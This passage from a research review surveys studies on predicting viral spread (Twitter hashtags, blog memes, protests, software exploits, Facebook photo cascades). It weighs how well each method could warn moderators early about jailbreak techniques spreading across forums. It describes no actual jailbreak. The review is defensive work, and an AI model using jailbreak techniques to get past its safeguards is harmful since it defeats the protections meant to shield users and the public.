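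The estimate of infectivity was crude. In simulations, where Li and colleagues knew the true values, it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in them. It also failed to predict popularity in the real data when they used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. This rough measure of speed still outperformed three measures of dispersion, which is a little surprising and suggests that a better measure of speed might outperform them by more. Speed is also the best guide to the popularity of photos shared on Facebook.

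Li and colleagues think hashtags differ from retweets because many people pick up hashtags outside the network. For example, people watching the same football final may type the same hashtag without seeing it in anyone's tweet. A burst of tweets caused by the broadcast reveals little about how readily people copy the hashtag from one another. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, the researchers found an earlier tweet with the same hashtag by one of the user's contacts in only 24% of cases. For retweets, they found a contact who had already retweeted the same thing in 46% of cases.

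Both figures are too low because the network leaves out one-way follows, but the gap is still large enough to cast some doubt on the comparison with infections. The simple cascade model partly allows for outside sources by restarting from a random user about once in every seven steps, so a match with that model doesn't show that a hashtag spread along links.

Dispersion seems to carry information that speed doesn't, since the predictor that used both did best. Which is more useful probably depends on how people come across the item, but a moderator who can measure both doesn't need to choose.

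### How early is the fiftieth tweet?

The predictions came later than "the first 50 tweets" suggests, because the researchers had only a tenth of all tweets. A typical hashtag had already appeared in about 500 tweets by the time the fiftieth appeared in their sample.

The true number may be higher still. A tweet can be matched to a community only if its author is in the network, and the network contained about 4% of the users in the sample. Li and colleagues report that these users posted about 12 million tweets, roughly a tenth of the sample. If Weng and colleagues counted the first 50 tweets only among users in the network, those 50 would represent about 5,000 real tweets. That may still be early for a hashtag that millions of people go on to use, but it is hardly early for one that ends with 10,000 tweets.

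The first 50 tweets were at most a quarter of the total for #ThoughtsDuringSchool, which reached at least 200 tweets in the data, but more than three quarters for #ProperBand, which stopped at 65. The fiftieth tweet counts as "early" for both hashtags only because the researchers fixed the number of tweets in advance.

Counting in tweets also leaves out the lead time, the hours or days between the warning and the peak. The 2013 study doesn't report it, and a forecast of popularity two months ahead doesn't provide it either, because a hashtag may peak on the second day.

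A more recent Reddit study, *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty), did measure time in hours. It tracked 37,799 meme posts in 25 forums between March and June 2025. About 4.8% of them went viral. Those posts took off after 29 minutes on average and grew fastest after about 7.6 hours, so a warning in the first hour would give a moderator most of a working day before growth peaked. People may rewrite and repost a jailbreak technique for weeks, though, so its lead time could be much longer than a single post's, but one would have to measure it.

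Dogan and colleagues also used a stricter test. They trained their program on posts from before 16 May and tested it on posts from that date onwards, as a moderator would have to. The ten-part test used for the hashtags is less realistic if it mixes dates, because the program can then learn from hashtags that appeared after the one it is judging. This may not matter much within a single month, but it would matter more for jailbreaks, because the models and forums may change a great deal in a year.

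Because the data end on 25 April, a hashtag that first appeared on 20 April had less than a week to become popular, while one from late March had a month. Some of the predictor's apparent false alarms may have been hashtags that became popular in May.

Weng (2015), in *Learning Human Dynamics with Big Data from Online Social Networks*, lists several broader problems with this kind of research. A sample may not represent its platform well, and most studies cover one platform over a short period. Many datasets are also closed, so outsiders can't check the findings. Li and colleagues did have access to the hashtag data, but they tested a related question on the same month of Twitter, so their work can't show whether the result holds in another year or on another site.

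### Wide appeal

Early dispersion might predict popularity for at least two reasons. Dispersion may itself help a hashtag spread, as it helps an infection. Or the hashtag may appeal to many kinds of people, which would cause both the early dispersion and the later popularity. Weng and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, suggesting that a concentrated hashtag may interest only certain communities, while a dispersed one may have universal appeal.

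The names of the two example hashtags fit this. Almost anyone who has been to school can add to #ThoughtsDuringSchool, while #ProperBand sounds like it is for people with strong opinions about music. Someone might well have guessed from the names alone which would do better.

Shubeck and Huette tested whether wording alone can predict success. They described 268 internet memes by 15 features, such as length, emotional words and swearing, and trained a small neural network to tell the more popular half from the less popular half, without any information about who had shared them. On 25 new memes, it was right 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the percentages they report imply that 15 of the 25 were successful. Calling every meme successful would therefore have scored 60%, and the network got only five more right. The memes also came from an online encyclopedia,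 so complete failures were probably rare. Still, the result is some reason to think that part of what dispersion measures is present in the item itself.

The forecast is the same whichever explanation is right, but moderators usually want to act on it, and then the cause matters. If crossings between communities drive the spread, removing a technique from a few bridges could contain it. If wide appeal drives it, people in the other communities will probably find the technique some other way, and it would be better to make it stop working.

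The explanations also predict different outcomes when somebody spreads an item on purpose. An advertiser could plant a dull hashtag in ten communities on the same day. Its entropy would be high, so a predictor trained on ordinary hashtags would probably flag it as likely to become popular. That might prove right if dispersion itself helps a hashtag spread, but if dispersion is only a sign of appeal, the hashtag would fade as soon as the advertiser stopped.

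The cleanest way to separate the two would be to randomly assign similar items to be posted in one community or in several, then track their spread. Researchers should not do this with working jailbreaks, but they could try it with harmless prompts.

### What would differ for jailbreaks

A moderator could measure a jailbreak's appeal more directly than a hashtag's, which is hard to define. Much of a jailbreak's appeal presumably depends on whether it works, on how many models and for how many kinds of request. A model maker can test all of these within hours of finding a prompt. If wide appeal explains most of the hashtag result, these tests might predict spread as well as dispersion does, and they would need only one copy of the prompt. If adding dispersion to the test results still improved the forecast, that would suggest the pattern of spread matters too.

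Dispersion may also be easier to fake on forums. Infomap assigns each Twitter user to one community, so one person can't make a hashtag look dispersed by tweeting it repeatedly. But if a moderator treats each forum as a community, one person can make a jailbreak technique look dispersed by posting about it on several forums. Counting people instead of posts would help when people use the same name on every forum, but they may have good reason not to.

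On the other hand, a jailbreak prompt's appearance in a new forum is better evidence of copying than a hashtag's appearance in a new community. Two people can easily invent the same three-word hashtag or hear it on television, but they are very unlikely to write the same prompt of several hundred words independently. The evidence is weaker when a moderator groups differently worded prompts into one technique, because two people may well think of the same general approach.

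The shortage of examples is a more serious problem. A random forest needs many successes and failures to learn from, and Weng and colleagues could draw on millions of hashtags. A moderator might have records of 100 techniques, only ten of which became widespread. With so few successes, a simple rule, such as a warning when entropy passes 2 bits, would be wiser than training 500 decision trees. Even that cutoff would have to come from jailbreak data, because the maximum entropy depends on the number of communities. With four forums, the maximum is 2 bits, so no technique could pass the cutoff, although a hashtag on Twitter easily could.

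Finally, nobody was trying to stop the hashtags. If a model maker notices that a jailbreak technique has reached six forums and blocks it the next day, the technique may never become widespread, and the records will include a technique that dispersed early but failed. A predictor trained on those records could wrongly learn that early dispersion doesn't lead to wide use. To avoid this, the moderator would have to record when each defence changed and exclude the techniques that the change cut short, or treat them separately.

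## Blog posts as early warning of memes, protests and cyberattacks

In *Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events*, Colbaugh and Glass (2012) counted how many communities an item had reached within a fixed time, which was 12 hours in the first case. The hashtag study instead used a fixed number of tweets, however long they took to appear. Richard Colbaugh, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, and Kristin Glass, of New Mexico Tech, had already described early dispersion as a warning sign in 2010, three years before the hashtag study. They later tested it on protests and cyberattacks, which are closer to jailbreaks than hashtags are because somebody usually wants to stop them.

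### A movement that jumps between communities

Their idea came from a model of social movements in which each person is a potential member, a member or a former member. Members recruit potential members, former members talk members into leaving, and some members lose interest on their own. Inside a community, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so the share of members rises and falls smoothly. Between communities, the movement spreads in jumps. A community has no members until somebody brings the movement in from another community, and this is more likely when the other community has more members.

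A movement has to pass two thresholds to spread widely. Within a community, members must recruit at least as fast as they lose interest, much as R0 must be at least 1 for an epidemic. There must also be a minimum rate of contact between communities, but a few links turned out to be enough.

Colbaugh and Glass then set up ten communities, made 1% of the population members of a movement, and varied only how many communities those members were spread across, from one to all ten. The probability of wide spread rose roughly linearly with that number. A likely reason is that a movement that can grow at all needs only a few people to start it in a community, so extra members would be more useful elsewhere.

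These probabilities are really ceilings. Instead of running the model thousands of times, Colbaugh and Glass looked for a quantity *A*, which they call altitude, that is never negative and never rises on average. For any such quantity,

$$P(\text{reaching altitude } h) \le \frac{A_{\text{start}}}{h}$$

For example, a gambler with $10 in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $100. On a smaller network of 2,000 people in two communities, calculating the ceilings took less than 1% of the computing time of a full simulation. The ceilings were close to the simulation's results, so they are probably a fair guide to the larger network too.

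Members in this model are equally persuasive wherever they are, so dispersion itself makes the movement spread further. This suggests that one of the two explanations for the hashtag result could be right, but doesn't confirm it, since real items also differ in appeal.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, repeated the analysis for complex contagions and again found that early dispersion should predict wide spread. This seems to contradict the simulation by Nematzadeh and colleagues, in which a contagion spread further when its first adopters were grouped together. The difference may arise because people in that simulation adopted once a set share of their contacts had, while in Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer's model the probability of adopting rises with each contact who adopts. Early dispersion therefore seems to be a good sign of wide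 spread when a few exposures are sometimes enough, but not when people wait for a large share of their friends to adopt.

The model also gave a reason to watch the core of the network, a small group of sites that are densely linked to one another and close to everything else. To find it, a program removes every site with only one link, and repeats this until no such sites remain. It then does the same for sites with two links, then three, and so on, and the last group removed is the core.

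### The algorithm

Colbaugh and Glass turned these ideas into a procedure with five steps:

1. List keywords for the event or phrase of interest.
2. Collect blogs and the links between them at regular intervals, and mark each blog as active if it has a post containing a keyword.
3. Combine these snapshots into one map and divide it into communities (by modularity) and into core and outer layers.
4. Calculate the features of the spread so far.
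5. Give the features to a classifier that has learned from past cases, and issue a warning if it predicts a large reaction.

The classifier is a collection of decision trees, like the one in the hashtag study. Four of its features describe how the item is spreading: the number of posts so far, the rate at which new ones appear, the number of communities with at least one post, and the number of core sites with at least one. For memes, it also uses four language features, which score the surrounding text for happiness, excitement, dominance and positive feeling.

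The dispersion feature is a count of communities, so it ignores how evenly discussion is spread among them. Colbaugh and Glass also calculated entropy, but mainly to graph how discussion had spread over time.

For jailbreaks, the first step would be the hardest, because people who share a technique may have no common name for it.

### Memes after 12 hours

The largest test used memes, here meaning short quoted phrases that spread online almost unchanged, such as "lipstick on a pig". An archive covering August to December 2008 held about 70,000 of them, with the time and address of each post. Colbaugh and Glass picked 100 at random from those with at least 1,000 posts and another 100 from those with no more than 100. They mapped about 550,000 websites and the 1.4 million links between them, and tested the classifier in ten parts, as Weng and colleagues later did.

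The language features alone gave 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the four features of early spread, accuracy was 84% after 12 hours, 92% after 24 and 94% after 48. The number of communities was the most useful feature each time. The original 2010 version, *Toward Emerging Topic Detection for Business Intelligence*, reported almost the same figures, as well as 97.5% after 120 hours.

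Twelve hours is about 0.5% of the average meme's lifespan, which was roughly 100 days. However, lifespan runs until the last post, and a meme may peak long before that, so the warning may not be as early as the percentage makes it seem.

Where a meme's early posts appeared seems to have mattered more than how many there were. A meme with more posts has more chances to reach new communities, so the count of communities could simply reflect the count of posts. But the median successful meme took 18.5 hours to collect five posts, while the median unsuccessful one took 10.1. If the 12 hours were counted from the first post, most successful memes had fewer than five posts by the end of them, while the typical unsuccessful meme had at least five.

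Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer compared the method with a version that used the language features and the number and rate of posts, but no network information. Adding the two network features, the count of communities and the count of core sites, improved accuracy, most of all in the first hours. They plot the improvement but don't give numbers for it. Because they added both features together, the comparison doesn't show how much dispersion contributed by itself.

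The choice of memes made the task easier than a moderator's. Colbaugh and Glass left out every meme with between 101 and 999 posts, and the archive had already dropped those with fewer than 15. Hits are much easier to tell from flops when the test includes nothing moderately popular. Colbaugh and Glass also drew the map after the memes had spread, starting from websites where these 200 memes had appeared, whereas a moderator would have to draw it before knowing where anything would spread.

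The 2010 paper also examined which sites pick up successful memes early. Of about 2,400 news sites and blogs that posted early on at least one of 50 successful memes, 33 posted early on such memes more often than chance would predict. The test assumed that all sites were equally likely to post early, so a large news site could pass it by covering nearly everything. But four of the 33 were also less likely than chance to mention memes that failed, which wide coverage can't explain.

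About 64% of the best early sites belonged to the innermost core of 324 websites. Picking the 324 sites with the most incoming links would have found only 36% of the best early sites. A moderator who can't watch every forum could use the core to decide which ones to watch, because it can be worked out from links alone, before any technique has spread.

### What 92% accuracy means when success is rare

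Half the memes in the test were successful. In practice most fail, and this changes what a warning is worth. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of failures that the method wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose that 1 meme in 100 goes viral and that the method correctly classifies 92% of the memes that go viral and 92% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 memes, 100 go viral, and the method flags 92 of them. It also flags 8% of the other 9,900, which is 792 false warnings. Only 92 of the 884 warnings are right, a precision of about 10%.

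The same calculation for the other accuracies gives the following results per 10,000 memes.

| Hours since the meme appeared | Accuracy | True warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 84% | 84 | 1,584 | 5% |
| 24 | 92% | 92 | 792 | 10% |
| 48 | 94% | 94 | 594 | 14% |
| 120 | 97.5% | 98 | 248 | 28% |

Even these figures are probably too high, because the 9,900 failures would include the moderately popular memes that the test left out, and the method would presumably flag more of those. For half of the warnings to be right after 24 hours, the method would have to correctly rule out about 99.1% of failures instead of 92%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that never issued a warning would be right 99% of the time.

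A precision of 10% is still ten times the base rate, which may be enough if the response takes little effort. Moderators could review the 884 flagged items by hand instead of all 10,000 and still see most of the ones that matter. Blocking 884 techniques to stop 92 would be much harder to defend. The table also suggests acting in stages, with a closer look after 12 hours and stronger measures only after several days, if the technique hasn't peaked by then.

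### Protests

Colbaugh and Glass next tested the algorithm on 14 events that had seemed likely to set off large protests. Seven did, including the first publication of the Danish cartoons of Muhammad in 2005 and that year's riots in France. The other seven didn't, including Pope Benedict's 2006 lecture that quoted a hostile remark about Islam. They trained the algorithm on half of the events and had it classify the other half, then swapped the halves. It classified all 14 correctly, and the number of communities was again the most useful feature.

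It may have picked up the kind of difference seen between the two best-known cases. With the cartoons, the entropy of blog discussion rose sharply a few weeks before the number of posts did, and both rose before any violence. With the pope's lecture, entropy stayed low, and any increase came after the increase in posts.

Fourteen correct answers are unlikely to be luck, but a method that is right only 81% of the time would still classify all 14 independent events correctly about once in 20 attempts.

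The more serious problem is how the posts were selected. The algorithm used posts from the eight weeks ending two weeks before the protests began for events that led to protests, and from the eight weeks immediately after the event for the others. It may therefore have been comparing different stages of a discussion. A live warning system couldn't select posts this way, because it would need the date of a protest that hasn't happened yet.

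The rule makes little sense for some events, such as the French riots. The riots began on the night of the two deaths that provoked them, so posts from at least two weeks earlier can't have been about those deaths. If the algorithm still classified the riots correctly, it must have used some other difference between the two sets of posts.

### Denial-of-service attacks

The third test concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Colbaugh and Glass chose seven politically motivated attacks, such as those on Estonia in 2007 and PayPal in 2010, and compared them with 13 other events. Six were earthquakes, power cuts and similar accidents that disrupted the internet, and seven were periods when people online discussed attacking US government agencies but no attack succeeded.

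The algorithm classified all 20 events correctly using posts up to one week before each attack, and 19 of them (95%) using posts up to two weeks before. The number of communities was again the best feature. Before the attack connected with WikiLeaks in November 2010, entropy rose several days ahead of any surge in posts.

Two weeks' notice would be very valuable to a moderator, but the test is easier than it looks. Nobody discusses an earthquake before it happens, so a program could dismiss the six accidents because there was no earlier talk of attacks. That leaves seven attacks and seven periods of idle talk, as many events as in the protest test. All the idle talk was about US agencies, while the attacks had targets from Estonia to PayPal, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish conversations by their targets.

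The observation periods differed here too, with five weeks of posts for each attack (four in the harder version) and six weeks for everything else. Longer periods tend to include more communities, so this should have made the attacks look less dispersed and the task harder. But the classifier could still have used the difference in period length, which had nothing to do with attacks, to tell the two groups apart.

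These two tests justify trying the method on a larger scale, but not much more. A proper trial would need thousands of cases, a record of each outcome, and forecasts made with only the information available at the time. Software security comes closest to meeting these requirements.

### Which software flaws will attackers use?

People report tens of thousands of new software security flaws each year, but attackers exploit only a small share of them. Estimates in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) range from 2% to 5%. Defenders can't fix everything at once, so they need to know which flaws attackers will exploit. Moderators have much the same problem with jailbreaks, but software defenders have two advantages. Every publicly listed flaw has an official number, known as a CVE, which makes mentions of it easy to search for. Security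 companies and government agencies also keep lists of the flaws that attackers have exploited.

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, built what they believed was the first detector to use social media for early warning of real attacks. They collected tweets containing "CVE" for a year from February 2014. The tweets mentioned 5,865 newly disclosed flaws, and the researchers found evidence that 77 of them (1.3%) were exploited in real attacks. They trained a classifier on the words in the tweets, statistics about the tweets and their authors, and information from official databases.

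In a year of Twitter data, about 90% of the flaws, including nearly half of the exploited ones, appeared in fewer than 50 tweets. A predictor that waited for 50 tweets, as the hashtag predictor did, would have made no forecast for any of these. Jailbreak techniques may be just as hard to forecast from posts, since their heaviest users may post about them the least.

The record of attacks was also incomplete. It came from the security company Symantec, which had no product for Linux, and 41 of the 77 exploited flaws were in Microsoft or Adobe software. Some of the flaws counted as unused had probably been exploited without Symantec detecting it. A moderator who counts public posts would similarly underestimate the use of a jailbreak technique that people use mostly in private.

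Sabottke and colleagues also considered opponents who post misleading tweets. The simplest opponent tweets random CVE numbers with security terms, while the most capable buys accounts and copies the pattern of tweets about exploited flaws. People who share jailbreaks could similarly promote useless techniques to distract moderators.

*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) found that models with Twitter features did no better than a baseline that used each flaw's official description and severity score. Waiting for enough tweets also delayed the forecast. The paper also reports that the fake tweets in the 2015 simulations did only modest damage.

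Its results also illustrate the base-rate problem. A model with all the features was right 90.2% of the time, but its precision was 46.6% and its recall 34.2%. These figures imply that attackers had exploited about 9% of the flaws in the test. A program that always answered "not exploited" would therefore have been right about 91% of the time, slightly more often than the model.

Predictors can also go out of date. Dumitraș (2015) describes an attempt to repeat an earlier experiment that predicted whether anyone would publish code demonstrating a flaw. The attempt did not reproduce the original performance, because people now published such code on scattered blogs and mailing lists instead of in central databases, and a smaller share of flaws was exploited. A moderator would likewise need to keep checking a predictor against recent cases.

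Other researchers have studied the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. Almukaynizi and colleagues (2017) used mentions of software flaws there and elsewhere online to identify those that attackers would exploit. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (2018) mapped who replied to whom on dark-web forums. It identified experts, whose posts about popular flaws quickly attracted attention, to help forecast attacks on companies. This approach measures influence within a group of forums, and a flaw could score highly without ever spreading beyond a single community.

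### GitHub, Twitter and Reddit

Shrestha, Sathanur and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple social platforms reveal actionable signals for software vulnerability awareness*, tracked the same software flaws across GitHub, Twitter and Reddit from January 2015 to September 2017, as a test of dispersion requires. Of the 21,795 flaws they found, 12,928 were mentioned on GitHub, 11,448 on Twitter and 5,297 on Reddit. Only 4,798 of those mentioned on Twitter were also mentioned on GitHub, and only a small fraction were mentioned on all three platforms.

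Discussion usually began on GitHub. Nearly a quarter of the flaws appeared on at least one of the platforms before the official US database published them, on average 87 days earlier. This long lead is over a database that people update by hand, not over attackers.

More severe flaws had larger and deeper discussions, especially on Twitter. This is some evidence for the wide-appeal explanation, because severity is a property of the flaw itself. But most of the study measured awareness, and it didn't test whether a flaw discussed on several platforms was more likely to be exploited than one discussed just as much on a single platform.

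### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The most widely used forecasts come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, an association of security teams. Each day, EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each software flaw within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of its inputs, including the flaw's age, the software's maker, whether exploit code is available, and mentions of the flaw online.

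Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 for 15 June 2026. The company, whose team helped create EPSS, scores a model by how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. On data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. A system with years of recorded outcomes and a wide range of inputs can therefore forecast, though far from perfectly, which few of more than 318,000 flaws will be exploited. A simpler rule, to fix every flaw with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, would mean fixing more than half of all published flaws.

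Part of the new version came from Akhoundali and colleagues, who measured the popularity of exploit code on GitHub. For each flaw, they counted how many different people had created, starred (bookmarked) or copied a project containing code to exploit it.

They then treated every flaw with more than a certain number of people as likely to be exploited. To imitate a real forecast, they chose the cutoff using one year's data and tested it on the next. The best cutoff varied between 11 and 27 people, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 0.51 every year. If precision and recall were equal, both would be about 51%. This is impressive for a single number that anyone can calculate, but the method covers only the roughly 2.5% of flaws that have exploit code on GitHub.

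Akhoundali and colleagues report that EPSS once included tweet counts, but has apparently stopped since Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Reddit restricted access in the same year. A moderator who relied on posts from several platforms could suddenly lose the warning system because of a business decision at one of them.

Scores that rank flaws well may still come too late. *FORGE* (2026) cites research showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when serious flaws enter the US government's list of exploited flaws, by which time attacks have already begun. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the date a flaw joins that list doesn't show when exploitation started, so it can't be used to calculate the true lead time. The time available is also shrinking, as the median gap between a flaw's publication and the first exploit code on GitHub fell from six days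 in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025.

The number of exploited flaws depends on the source. The US government's list had 1,513 entries in February 2026, while a list from the company VulnCheck had 4,599. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4* refers to evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. A forecast could have low precision when tested against the government's list and high precision when tested against Empirical Security's evidence. Anyone who tests predictions about jailbreaks will have to define "widespread" before looking at the results, because the definition could easily change how accurate the predictions appear.

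### Whether spread across platforms helped

Online attention helps to predict exploitation in some cases. GitHub activity was useful enough for EPSS to adopt, while Twitter didn't improve on official descriptions in the 2017 test. But these are counts of people or mentions, and none of this work shows that spread across platforms or communities improves predictions beyond those counts. One could check this with existing data by taking flaws with the same number of mentions a week after publication, and comparing how often those mentioned on one platform and those mentioned on three were later exploited.

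Even a negative result wouldn't settle the question for jailbreaks. A single criminal group can exploit a software flaw on thousands of computers without anyone else learning how, whereas a jailbreak technique, like a meme, becomes widespread only if many people take it up. But if a moderator is mainly worried about one capable person with a dangerous jailbreak, the software flaw is the better comparison, and the number of forums a technique has reached may be a poor guide to the harm it will do.

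## Facebook photo cascades and the limits of prediction

Weng and colleagues' hashtag predictor did not include speed, which may have made dispersion look more important than it is. On Facebook and several other sites, researchers have found that early speed predicts popularity better than any network feature they could measure.

### Will a photo's reshares double?

*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied cascades of photos on Facebook. A cascade starts when someone posts a photo, and grows as people reshare it from the original poster and from one another. The study followed 150,572 public photos from June 2013, each with at least five reshares, for 28 days. Facebook's records of clicks and views showed who had seen each photo through whom.

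Most photos get very few reshares, so always predicting a small cascade would usually be right. Filling the sample with large cascades avoids this problem, but the sample then no longer resembles the mix of photos on a platform. Cheng and colleagues instead took all the photos that had reached *k* reshares and tried to predict which would end up with more reshares than the group's median. Half of them do by definition, so random guessing is right 50% of the time whether *k* is 5 or 100.

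On Facebook, this amounts to predicting whether the number of reshares will double. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, which means that

$$P(\text{final size} \ge x \mid \text{size} \ge k) = \left(\frac{k}{x}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

where *α* is about 2. The probability is then simply *k*/*x*, which is one half when *x* is 2*k*.

The researchers gave a program the first five reshares of each photo and had it predict whether the photo would get at least ten. The table shows how often the program was right when it used different kinds of information.

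| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing only | 78.0% |
| Resharers only | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Structure of the cascade and network only | 67.1% |
| Original poster only | 63.7% |
| Photo and caption only | 55.8% |

Adding all the other information to timing raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Structure alone gave 67.1% accuracy, well above chance, but most of its information seems to overlap with what the program could learn from timing or from the resharers.

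Cheng and colleagues didn't map communities, so none of these results measures dispersion directly. They used rough substitutes, such as whether any of the first five resharers had no direct connection to the original poster, though a friend of a friend may well belong to the poster's own community. Predictions based on that feature alone were 65% accurate, about as good as any single structural feature, while predictions based on the average time between the later reshares were 73% accurate. It isn't even clear that spreading beyond the poster's direct connections predicts growth, because photos were more likely to double in reshares when the first three came directly from the original post.

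An accuracy of 79.5% is also less useful to a moderator than it sounds, because a photo that goes from five reshares to ten has not become widespread. Only 2% of the cascades that ordinary users started reached 100 reshares, and warnings about events that rare would have the same base-rate problem as with the blog memes. The program was less accurate for ordinary users, at just under 70%, than for the pages of companies and celebrities, at over 80%. Pages started 81% of the cascades, but the people who post jailbreaks are probably more like ordinary users.

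When Cheng and colleagues compared only the top and bottom quarters of the photos, accuracy rose from 79.5% to 92.6%. Colbaugh and Glass had similarly left out moderately popular memes, so much of their 92% accuracy may have come from that choice.

Waiting made the forecasts more accurate. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether one with five would get another five. Among photos that reached at least 100 reshares, accuracy rose steadily with each reshare included in the data, without leveling off. A moderator therefore has no natural moment to issue a warning and has to decide how much lead time to give up for fewer mistakes.

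### The same photo, posted many times

Cheng and colleagues tested whether speed predicts popularity only because better photos spread faster. They found 983 groups of cascades in which different people had posted the identical photo. The cascades within a group usually differed enormously in size. They drew ten at random from each group and had a program predict which would grow largest. It was right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and timing was again the most useful information.

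So speed helps predict how far a photo will spread even when the content is the same. It presumably reflects where the photo was posted, who was online and how prominently Facebook displayed it. This also weakens the idea that wide appeal alone determines spread, since copies of the same photo have the same appeal.

The order of uploads also mattered. In groups of at least ten uploads of the same photo, the largest cascade was twice as likely to be among the first fifth as among the last fifth. This may be because many people had already seen the photo before the later uploads. If jailbreaks behave similarly, the sixth forum to receive a prompt may add fewer new users than the second, especially if the forums share members.

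### Early speed on four other sites

The result also holds on other sites. Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, compared songs on Last.fm, photos on Flickr, books on Goodreads and links on Twitter. They used data on the first five people to adopt each item, for example by "loving" a song or giving a book at least four stars out of five, to predict whether it would end above the median in popularity. With all their information, they were right 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the site. With only the time an item took to reach its fifth adopter, they were right more than 70% of the time on every site and achieved nearly 97% of the full model's accuracy.

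Models that used timing also worked on sites they weren't trained on. One trained on the timing of song adoptions worked almost as well on books, even though the median time to a fifth adoption ranged from one day on Flickr to 15 days on Goodreads. Models without timing did badly on other sites, and two did worse than guessing when Shulman and colleagues applied them to Twitter.

For 12 of the 25 features, a higher value meant more popularity on one site and less on another. One of these was the number of separate groups the early adopters formed when the researchers counted only the links among them. This feature is roughly related to dispersion, so its inconsistency is probably the most worrying result here for applying the hashtag finding to jailbreaks. However, two adopters with no link between them may still belong to the same community, and five people can't show much of a pattern,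 whereas fifty tweets on a proper map of communities contain far more information.

Shulman and colleagues then compared only items that had collected exactly five adoptions in the same number of days. Accuracy fell below 65% on all three sites with enough data for this test. Most of the accuracy now came from features other than timing, which also predicted popularity better than they had without the matching. Among items that had spread equally fast, then, information about the network helped to predict popularity, but only a little.

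### How much is luck?

Some of the remaining error would persist even with perfect data. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. They invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

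Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and a similar mix of people, so large differences between worlds had to come from chance and from people following one another. A song could do well in one world and badly in another. The songs that people liked best when they chose independently rarely did poorly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made the popular songs more dominant and the winners harder to predict.

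A site that ranks jailbreaks by votes resembles this second version. Luck probably matters less for jailbreaks than for songs, because a prompt that doesn't work will disappoint people everywhere. Among the prompts that work, though, an early lead in votes may determine which one people copy.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed participants an inverted version of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Someone who inflated the votes for a jailbreak might therefore help make it popular, and a warning based on its early speed would then be right partly because of the manipulation.

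Luck makes an item's popularity harder to predict before it starts to spread than afterwards, because early counts already reflect some of that luck. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) reanalyzed the music data and presented methods for identifying the winners very early in each market's development.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to find the limit for forecasts made before any spread. They used facts about a tweet and its author to predict how many retweets it would get, for 852 million tweets with links from February 2015. They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in cascade size that a model explains. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. Their best model scored 0.48. A model using only the author's past success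 did almost as well, while one using only the tweet's content scored below 0.05.

Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on a network resembling Twitter to see whether better data would improve predictions. They knew each item's true infectiousness and starting point, so the only remaining uncertainty came from chance in transmission.

- If every item was equally infectious, R² was about 0.93.
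- If infectiousness varied between items by 15%, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each item. The likely reason is that the more infectious items produced larger cascades, whose sizes also varied more.
- If the items were identical but the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness was imprecise, R² also fell quickly. In one case it dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error grew from 20% to 30%.

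A model maker can test how well a new jailbreak works, but this would only roughly estimate how readily people will pass it on. These simulations suggest that such tests alone would forecast spread poorly. A forecast based on the first 50 posts doesn't have this limit. Martin and colleagues consider such forecasts less interesting because they amount to saying that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today". That is a fair objection for someone who wants to know how to write a hit, but it matters less to a moderator who only needs a warning.

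### Broadcasts, chains and the effect of size

Two cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure of the difference. Structural virality is the average distance between two people in the cascade:

$$v = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} d_{ij}$$

where *n* is the number of people, including the original poster, and *d_ij* is the number of steps between persons *i* and *j* along the links that show who got the item from whom.

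Suppose a photo reaches 100 people. If all of them get it directly from the poster, each is one step from the poster and two steps from everyone else, so *v* is 1.98. If the poster shares it with one person, who shares it with one other, and so on for 100 shares, *v* is 34. If the poster reaches ten people and each of them reaches nine more, *v* is about 3.6.

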